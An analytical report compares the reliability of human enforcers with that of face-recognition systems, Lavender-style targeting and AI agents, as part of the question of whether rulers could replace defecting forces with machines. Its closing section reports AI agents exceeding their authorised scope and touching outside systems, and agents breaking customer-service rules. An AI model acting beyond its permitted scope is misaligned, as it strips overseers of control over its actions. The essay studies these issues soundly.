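Russian police have also made serious mistakes with face matching. Russian media reported in 2023 that detectives had arrested Alexander Tsvetkov, a scientist who studied rivers and lakes, for murders committed about twenty years earlier. A program had found a 55 per cent resemblance between him and a sketch of the suspect. Colleagues said he had been on an expedition with them at the time of the murders, but he spent about ten months in custody. Nobody outside the Russian state knows how many similar cases there have been.

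Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, can detain a harmless person even when they have identified that person correctly. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officers' reports, and flags people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officers used with the platform and published its findings in 2019. It found that officers had to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, had little to do with their neighbours or avoided using the front door.

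The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked government documents in *China Cables* (2019). According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and holding another 706 as criminal suspects.

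That looks like high precision only if every detainee was a real target, and the government's definition was so broad that ordinary behaviour could make someone a target. In 2020, Human Rights Watch examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, another part of the region, and concluded that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful, non-violent conduct. Nearly all of these flags were probably false positives if the authorities wanted to find people planning violence, but the authorities may have counted hardly any as mistakes if they wanted to frighten a whole population into obedience.

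### Lavender

The most detailed account of an error rate for lethal targeting is Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published by the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

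According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved its wide use about two weeks into the war, knowing it was wrong about roughly one person in ten. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were not militants.

The sample makes Lavender better documented than most police tools, but its error rate is still uncertain. A check of 300 people that found 90 per cent correctly marked would have a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points. The bigger problem is that the threshold changed. One source told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on where officers set the bar for being a Hamas operative. A lower bar would presumably add people with weaker links to the group,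 and the 10 per cent error figure would then be too low. The checkers also needed intelligence on who belonged to Hamas, and any mistakes in it would carry over into their results.

The sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or less than six working weeks. The check could remove women the system had marked, but it could hardly tell a militant from a civil defence worker or a relative using a militant's old phone.

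The sources also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in a strike on some senior commanders. Suppose officers approved 100 strikes on suspected junior militants, each killing 15 civilians. At a 10 per cent error rate, ten of the targets would be misidentified, but 1,500 bystanders would die even if every target were correctly identified. This example uses the permitted maximum and doesn't estimate what happened, but under such limits a more accurate system would have given civilians little protection.

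The Israeli military disputed the account, telling the *Guardian* in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that its procedures required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. The denial and the account are partly compatible, since officers could have used a database's scores as a list whatever its official purpose, but they conflict directly on how carefully people checked the names.

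Later reporting supports what the sources said about civilian deaths more than what they said about the error rate. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that its forces had followed the law. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year. That was about 17 per cent of the roughly 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The military disputed these figures. Even if they are right, they do not show how many people Lavender misidentified, because they do not separate people wrongly targeted from bystanders and they include deaths from every kind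 of attack. No independent measurement of Lavender's error rate has appeared.

### Who checks, and who acts

Police in London can report a false alert rate because an officer usually stops the person within minutes and finds out who he is. Elsewhere, authorities often have no such check. If a British detective drops a wrong lead, an audit may never count the mistake. A detainee in Xinjiang cannot make the police record that his electricity use was innocent, and after an air strike there may be nobody left to question. The best error figures therefore come from the places where mistakes are easiest to correct, and they are a poor guide to how the same technology performs when a government that does not look for its mistakes uses it.

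All of these tools assist human enforcers, and none makes an arrest or drops a bomb by itself. Cameras do the work of lookouts who would otherwise have to memorise thousands of faces, and Lavender reportedly did much of the work of the analysts who compile target lists. But the app in Xinjiang sends police officers to people's doors, and Mobile Fortify needs an agent to hold the phone. The evidence therefore does not show how well a machine would perform if it also had to make the arrest.

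People still make decisions even where the software is most accurate. On the same day as the Ilford operation, cameras in Harrow produced 11 alerts, and police classed all of them as true. Officers made four arrests and took no action in six cases. Some of those six people may have been on the list because of court conditions they were obeying, which an officer could discover only by talking to them.

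## How reliable are human enforcers?

A ruler considering replacing police officers with machines needs to know how often the officers fail. An officer may fail by mistake, such as stopping a stranger instead of a wanted man, or by refusing, such as recognising the man and letting him go. Outsiders often can't distinguish mistakes from refusals, and some officers rely on that. An officer who lets a protest organiser walk past can say he didn't notice her, so some of what a ruler counts as human error is probably quiet refusal.

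### Mistakes

The obvious human benchmark for facial recognition is the officer who compares a stranger with a photograph. David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014). The officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6 per cent of genuine ones. They did no better than the general population on a standard face-matching test, and the more experienced officers were no more accurate than the others.

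Suppose one traveller in 1,000 uses another person's passport. Officers with these error rates would turn back about 61 of every 1,000 travellers, and on average fewer than one of the 61 would be an impostor. Their precision would be 1.4 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the imaginary tool in the country of ten million, where opponents were equally rare. Real officers would presumably turn back far fewer people, but they would then miss more impostors.

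In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues had people and software rate the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs for how likely each pair was to show one person. The score is the chance that a pair showing one person gets a higher rating than a pair showing two people, so guessing would score 0.5. The median student scored 0.68. The median forensic examiner, who had up to three months to finish, scored 0.93, and the best software scored 0.96.

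Individuals varied widely in both studies, so White and colleagues recommended choosing staff for their ability to match faces. A ruler could do the same, which would raise the reliability threshold a machine has to meet.

Officers are not very accurate with guns either. RAND, an American research institute, found that between 1998 and 2006 New York police officers hit their target with about 18 per cent of their shots in gunfights and about 30 per cent when nobody was shooting back. In August 2012 two New York officers killed a gunman outside the Empire State Building, and their bullets and fragments wounded nine bystanders.

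A machine could probably beat these figures and still be far from perfect. But the figures cover only narrow tasks with a known right answer. Nobody has measured a comparable error rate for deciding whether a crowd is dangerous, because people disagree about the right answer even afterwards.

### Counting refusals

Researchers who study defection, when security forces stop serving the government, count different things as defection. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to topple a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted only large-scale, systematic failures to carry out a government's orders, not routine desertion by individuals.

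*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) used a narrower definition, which required part of the army, paramilitaries or police to switch sides and openly support the opposition. Its unit of observation is the campaign-year, so a five-year campaign provides five observations.

The US Army treats soldiers as deserters once they have been absent without leave for 30 days. The Associated Press reported that 4,698 soldiers deserted in the 2007 fiscal year.

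| Source | What counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Chenoweth | Large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders | Successful nonviolent campaigns | 52% |
| Stephan and Chenoweth | Large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders | Successful violent campaigns | 32% |
| Dworschak | Forces openly joining the opposition | Campaign-years, 1981–2006 | 22% |
| US Army, 2007 | Long absence without leave | Soldiers, over one year | 0.9% |
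| Hertle, on Leipzig | Not turning up on 9 October 1989 | Members of five militia companies | 42–60% |

None of these figures measures the chance that a soldier will refuse to fire on a crowd. Stephan and Chenoweth's percentages cover only campaigns that won, so they show how often winners benefited from defection, not how often forces defect. They also imply that nearly half of nonviolent victories came without large-scale defection. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials may shift their loyalty even when soldiers do not, as in many of the revolutions of 1989.

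Dworschak's rate has a different problem, which is that 336 of his 928 campaign-years have no data on whether anyone defected. If 22 per cent of the other 592 had a defection, that is about 130 campaign-years. The rate across all 928 would then be 14 per cent if nobody defected in the missing years and 50 per cent if somebody defected in every one. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide.

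Campaigns of this kind are uncommon. The latest version of NAVCO, the dataset that began with Stephan and Chenoweth's work, covers 627 mass mobilizations between 1900 and 2021, according to Harvard's Ash Center. If there were 120 countries on average over that period, each would have had one about every 23 years. Many soldiers would face at most one in their career.

Old rates may also be a poor guide to the present. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) describes a version of NAVCO that follows 389 campaigns from 1945 to 2013 year by year. The data show that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001. The decline doesn't prove that soldiers have become more obedient, because campaigns can fail for other reasons.

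### How much does defection matter?

Stephan and Chenoweth report that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. This figure is a ratio of odds, so it sounds larger than it is. Suppose that without defections one campaign succeeds for every two that fail, ignoring partial successes. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 23 successes for every failure, which raises the chance of success from 33 to 96 per cent. That is still a very large effect, but the estimate is based on only 94 campaigns and could be far off. Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant effect for violent campaigns. *Interacting with Security Forces* (Nennstiel 2025), a review of research on disobedience, cites a later analysis of 80 nonviolent campaigns in which major defections raised the likelihood of success by nearly 60 per cent.

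It is also unclear how often defection causes a government to fall. Since soldiers prefer to be on the winning side, some defect only because the government is already falling. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of each campaign, and they acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality. Replacing soldiers who would have defected only at the very end would help a ruler less than the figure of 46 suggests.

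Researchers have also disagreed about whether peaceful protest makes defection more likely. Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant difference between nonviolent and violent tactics, but Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, later held that nonviolent tactics are much more likely to produce defection. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that the evidence was mixed partly because earlier measures lumped together very different acts.

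Dahl and colleagues find that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime, voice support for the opposition or withdraw their support from the regime. Desertion and side-switching are more likely in violent campaigns. They explain this by the different consequences soldiers face for repressing, fighting and leaving in each kind of campaign. A policeman facing an unarmed crowd can do nothing without much danger from the crowd, but a soldier who does nothing in a civil war may be shot, so he has more reason to run away or join the other side.

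Dworschak's 22 per cent figure excludes shirking, so it would miss the militiamen who stayed at home in Leipzig and probably many other refusals in peaceful protests, where shirking is most likely. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that covers both kinds of campaign, which should make this undercounting easier to correct.

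### Orders that nobody gives

A ruler who expects his troops to refuse an order has good reason not to give it. Dworschak cites research showing that military leaders also avoid ordering deployments that might divide their soldiers and cause units to break away. When soldiers' likely refusal prevents an order, that order never appears in any record.

Suppose a ruler considers ordering his troops to fire on protesters 100 times over his career. In 30 cases he expects them to refuse, so he gives no order. He gives the order in the other 70, and they refuse in seven. A historian who counts only the orders given will find a refusal rate of 10 per cent. If he was right about the 30 cases, his troops would have refused in 37 cases out of 100, and refusal or the expectation of it protected people in all 37. A ruler with obedient machines could have given all 100 orders.

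Rulers also choose which units to send. If they send the ones they trust most, the recorded rate applies to those units, not to the whole army.

Other gaps in the data inflate the defection rate. Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their dataset leaves out nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed in their infancy, and call this the study's major limitation. If forces defected in 30 of 100 recorded campaigns, but loyal troops had quickly crushed another 50 that nobody recorded, the real rate would be 20 per cent. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording individual events. *Days of Rage*, by Chenoweth, Pinckney and Lewis, introduces a dataset of more than 100,000 hand-coded observations of violent and nonviolent methods in 21 countries. Even daily records, however, cannot include orders that a ruler considered but never gave.

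These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The first probably matters more for replacing human enforcers with machines, because machines would change which orders a ruler dares to give.

### When forces refuse and when they obey

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a crowd of supporters outside. The hardliners planned to have Alpha, a special KGB unit, storm the building early on 21 August. Alpha's officers balked, and army commanders who were supposed to help them stalled. The attack never began, and the defence minister withdrew the troops that day. Several commanders later claimed credit, so it is hard to tell who refused and who was waiting to see what everyone else did.

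General Rachid Ammar, the head of Tunisia's army, became famous for supposedly refusing President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali's order to shoot protesters during the revolution of January 2011, though later accounts have cast doubt on whether he ever received such an order. Dworschak's explanation for the defections is that Ben Ali had kept his army small and short of money. The first units to defect lacked the training and equipment to deal with mass protests, and other forces then joined them or stood idle. If this is right, the two kinds of unreliability are connected, since forces that cannot do a job well are more likely to refuse it.

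When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to South Korea's National Assembly, most of the soldiers only partly complied. Some broke windows and got into the building, but they did not stop lawmakers from meeting. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command later testified that he was ordered to drag lawmakers out, and that he told the units following him not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties passively.

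In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, but his refusal changed very little. A military court later sent him to prison. When troops first tried to enter the city, crowds blocked them without much violence. The leadership pulled the troops back, brought in more units from across the country and tried again on the night of 3 June. Soldiers, including men from Xu's army under other officers, shot their way to the square. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to a few thousand.

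The outcomes in Seoul and Beijing differed partly because the leaders had different amounts of time. Yoon needed soldiers to act within hours, so delay was enough to defeat him. China's leaders had two weeks to replace one general and work around reluctant troops. Slow obedience is therefore a much stronger check on a coup than on a long campaign of repression.

In January 2026, Iran's security forces obeyed orders to put down nationwide protests, shooting large numbers of demonstrators. The government put the death toll at 3,117, including members of its own forces, and human rights groups gave higher figures. No large unit is known to have changed sides. Individual officers may well have stayed at home or aimed over protesters' heads, but a communications blackout made such acts hard to document, and they did not stop the killing.

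A few months earlier, soldiers in Madagascar had brought down President Andry Rajoelina. Protests over power and water shortages began on 25 September 2025. At least 22 people had died by the time soldiers intervened, according to UN figures that DW reported and Rajoelina disputed. On 11 October, soldiers from the CAPSAT unit left their barracks, called on other forces to refuse orders to shoot, clashed with gendarmes and joined the crowd. Police had been using tear gas and stun grenades but left when the soldiers arrived, according to AFP's *Madagascar soldiers join protestors as thousands gather in Antananarivo* (2025).

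Africanews' *Madagascar* (2025) quotes Colonel Mickaël Randrianirina of the army unit CAPSAT, who told soldiers elsewhere to close their gates and stop listening to their superiors. The next day the unit installed a new military chief. DW's *Madagascar* (2025) said on 13 October that President Rajoelina had reportedly fled the country. In about two days, a refusal that began in one barracks had spread until the soldiers controlled the state.

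But this was also a coup. Randrianirina became president within a week, and SBS's *Madagascar president says coup attempt 'underway' as protesters install new army chief* notes that the same unit had played a major role in the coup that first brought Rajoelina to power in 2009. openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* reports that before Egypt's 2013 coup, some senior officers were privately asking opposition groups as early as February whether they would approve of the army removing President Mohamed Morsi. Soldiers who can refuse an order can also decide who governs, so a count of defections includes some that did little for democracy.

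Protesters can make soldiers and police more likely to refuse orders. Nennstiel describes how governments sometimes tell their forces that demonstrators are violent or work for foreigners, and how protesters try to correct this. Protesters have talked to soldiers in the street, used their arrests to speak to police in holding cells, and contacted officers through encrypted messages, as in Belarus in 2020 and Myanmar in 2021. Some movements have promised soldiers that they will keep their careers. *U.S. Military Training, External Support, and Security Defections during Nonviolent Resistance* (Kalin and Kirisci, 2024) finds that substantial Western support for a campaign might induce defections in armies with ties to the US military. Refusal therefore depends on arguments and promises as well as on the order itself, so it is hard for a ruler to predict.

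### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Datasets of campaigns provide little evidence of what individuals do when an order is monstrous and the victims cannot threaten the government. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) examines a German police battalion of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów and shoot the women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

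About a dozen men, a little over 2 per cent of the battalion, stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting began, by asking for other duties, hiding or repeatedly finding reasons to be elsewhere. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided or quit the shooting. The rest killed about 1,500 people that day.

These estimates come mainly from interrogations in the 1960s, when the men had reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Fear of punishment does not explain why so few refused. Trapp protected those who had stepped out, and Browning reports that no defendant in the post-war trials could document a case where someone was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

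An operation that needs k of its N members fails only if more than N − k refuse. If Trapp could have managed with 70 per cent of the men assigned to shoot, a refusal by 20 per cent would have spared the refusers from killing but saved no one in the village. Commanders also learned to demand less of reluctant men. In later massacres, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting, while the battalion's men rounded up victims or put them on trains. The battalion eventually took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and deporting 45,000 to the Treblinka death camp.

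Browning attributes much of the obedience to conformity, since a man who stepped out left an awful job to his comrades and risked looking weak. Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and argued that the men killed because they were antisemites who thought it right. The disagreement matters for the refusal check because Browning's account suggests more men might have refused if a few dozen had stepped forward at the start, while Goldhagen's implies most would have carried on anyway. The range of behaviour among men with a similar upbringing seems to favour Browning, though prejudice surely made it easier to conform.

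Either way, human refusal was a very weak protection for these victims. The policemen had no ties to them and had learned to despise them from years of propaganda. Soldiers facing a crowd in their own capital may see neighbours or relatives in it. A ruler who wants to persecute an isolated minority may gain little from obedient machines, because he can already find enough obedient people. He would gain much more from the machines if he wanted to attack the population his soldiers come from.

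### Why an average refusal rate misleads

A soldier who works 250 days a year for 20 years and disobeys on just one of them has obeyed on 99.98 per cent of his working days, which a manager would consider almost perfectly reliable. But if he disobeys on the day the president orders him to arrest the parliament, that refusal may matter more than his obedience on the other 4,999 days. The ruler can't predict it from his past obedience. Dahl (2016) notes in *Military Defection* that regimes which seem extremely stable can collapse rapidly in the face of nonviolent uprisings.

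Mistakes are usually distributed more evenly than refusals. A passport officer who accepts 14 per cent of photographs showing the wrong person will probably do so on quiet days as well as during a coup. Refusals cluster around particular orders and spread from one enforcer to another.

Reserves do not help when soldiers all refuse together, just as they do not help when robot guards all run the same faulty software. If 1,000 machines break down independently 5 per cent of the time, the ruler can compensate by sending 1,100. If 1,000 soldiers all refuse on one occasion in 20, their average failure rate is also 5 per cent, but on that occasion another 100 soldiers will refuse too.

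## How reliable are today's AI agents over long tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out a task over many steps. Facial recognition software only compares pictures, but an official who stops a family's benefits has to find the file, read the rules, check the family's income, write a letter and change a payment. A mistake at any stage can spoil the result. Michigan's MiDAS could handle such cases only by following fixed rules. An agent could in principle do everything the official does, so a ruler who wanted to replace officials would need to know how often an agent completes the whole task correctly.

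### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

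Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways without changing their meaning, altered the format of the data, and made tools fail 20 per cent of the time. Once each agent had finished, they asked it how confident it was. They also used a language model to check for broken rules.

Their measure of outcome consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of their attempts. One always succeeds at 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40, so p is either 1 or 0 and the agent scores 1. The other succeeds in three out of five attempts at every task, so p is 0.6 and the agent scores 0.04. An agent that always failed would also score 1, so the measure shows only whether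 a manager could learn which tasks to give an agent. Using only five attempts per task also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. If each attempt were a coin toss, the agent would score about 0.2 on average instead of zero.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they can solve a problem in more ways. The most capable model on the market may therefore not be the most predictable one for a ruler to use.

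Most models handled broken tools and altered formats well, but many did worse when the request was reworded. The latest models were generally only modestly better at handling rewording. In a large administration, hundreds of people phrase the same instruction differently, so a family's benefits could depend on how an official worded it.

The results on predictability were mixed. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning the confidence they report is closer to their real success rate. But calibration alone does not tell a supervisor which cases to check, because an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 70 per cent confidence every time. The supervisor also needs the agent to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench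 but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

Recent models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. Most violations were mild or moderate, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The language model that judged the violations may have made mistakes.

Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, and it lagged noticeably behind accuracy. (The overall score leaves out rule-breaking, because an average could hide a rare disaster.)

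Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent working alone needs to be more reliable than one assisting a person, who can catch its mistakes before they take effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. A government that can leave its citizens to suffer from its errors may let a much less reliable machine work alone than would an airline, which suffers from its own mistakes. Michigan, for example, let MiDAS issue fraud findings by itself, and reviewers later reversed most of those they examined.

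### Does reliability follow from capability?

One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and one that rarely fails can't be very inconsistent. An agent that succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.16, but the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent.

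Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection is correct only if agents are perfectly accurate. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers will keep writing harder tests as agents improve. Meanwhile, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how safe they are to use.

They are right about present agents, but their point about harder tests matters less to a ruler. A fixed, routine job, such as checking whether a family qualifies for a benefit, does not get harder when researchers write harder tests. Once agents are nearly perfect at such a job, they will have lost most of their inconsistency in it. The reply is more convincing about changing conditions, because an agent can be almost perfect on the cases its developers tested and still fail badly when the forms or instructions look different.

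### How errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 37 per cent of such tasks (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish about 90 per cent. To finish 99 per cent, it can make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Real tasks are usually more forgiving, because an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. If it makes an error in 1 per cent of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them in time, it does as well as an agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent. A second agent could also check the work. However, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so the second agent might miss the same errors as the first.

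Errors compound only when steps depend on each other. A machine that decides 1,000 separate benefit claims with 99 per cent accuracy will get about ten wrong, without affecting the other 990. If it had to complete an operation of 1,000 linked steps with the same accuracy at each step, it would almost never finish. Much of the administrative work of repression consists of separate cases, such as names on a list, while seizing a capital city is closer to one long operation. The same machine could therefore be reliable enough for the administrative work but far too unreliable to seize the city.

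### Time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains the best-known measure of how agents perform on longer tasks. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses estimates for some of them. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating their success rate to the time people take. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which an agent's predicted success rate is 50 per cent. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended.

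Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If T is the 50 per cent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

0.5^(t / T)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks will complete a quarter of two-day tasks. An agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take about 5 hours and 99 per cent of tasks that take about 14 minutes.

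Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview allows a rough check of Ord's model. METR added Mythos to the chart in May 2026 with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of at least five hours, but the measured figure was a little over three, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Earlier models show a similar gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original METR paper, reports 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than those at 50 per cent, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

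Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis, which uses a more flexible curve called the Weibull. In this curve, a number k describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, so agents do better on very long tasks than the constant model predicts, but worse on short ones. The estimate for people is 0.37.

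The choice of curve has little effect on the estimated horizon at 50 per cent reliability but a very large effect at 99 per cent. The following figures are all based on a 50 per cent horizon of exactly 16 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds |
| METR's curve, set to match an 80% horizon of 3 hours | 3 hours | About 4 minutes |

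So the 99 per cent horizon is probably shorter than 14 minutes, but nobody has measured it. Ord calls 99 per cent horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Odd failures affect even the existing figures. When METR (2026) altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Agents do sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, but so do people. METR mentions research that found people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, so a ruler who demanded 99 per cent success on simple tasks would be asking for roughly what human staff already achieve.

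If progress continues, high reliability may arrive a few years after 50 per cent reliability. Ord calculated that, with the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, the 99 per cent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon. With a doubling time of four months, which is closer to recent estimates, the delay would be about two years under his original model and about three and a half with a k of 0.6. These delays are short compared with a dictator's career, but they assume that the trend continues and that the same curve still applies.

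These curves don't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. According to METR, when a GPT-5 agent repeatedly attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. That would give it an outcome consistency of at least 0.67. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, with every run succeeding or every run failing, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. METR's agents seem more consistent than Rabanser and colleagues' results would suggest, partly because METR's tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, so many are either trivial or hopeless for any given agent. A ruler could give an agent only the tasks it always completes,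 but could not identify those tasks with much confidence from a handful of trials.

Zhao also shows that we cannot infer from the shape of METR's curve that agents become safer as a task goes on. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half 10 per cent. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent. After 30 minutes, agents have failed at most of the hard tasks, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 1.5 per cent, although no single task has become safer. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests that the risk might even rise within a task, but this result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. If the risk does rise, a ruler would do better to divide long jobs into short ones and start each with a fresh agent.

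### Success in real work

Estimates for the strongest models are also very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate dropped to about seven hours when METR counted only the unpublished tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

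Figures from inside AI companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models to 25 per cent for writing some of the code that runs them.

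Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that a 16-hour horizon on tidy test tasks does not mean 16 hours of ordinary office work. But the two sets of figures measure task length differently. METR times capable newcomers with no background knowledge of the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would, while OpenAI presumably uses its own researchers' pace. An increase from 13 to 35 per cent in seven months is also fast, even if it is slower than some forecasts.

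METR's staff now put more weight on messy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents their latest results, published on 20 November, with harder and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that capabilities kept growing exponentially on work that a computer can check, such as coding, but that models were weaker where judgement mattered. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its employees found none of the tests useful.

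### Staying within orders

An agent can complete a task but exceed its orders in doing so. Pan and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure from wrong answers and broken software. They recommend describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access as if it were untrustworthy.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In other evaluations that year, developers had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards, and agents affected real outside systems they were not supposed to touch.

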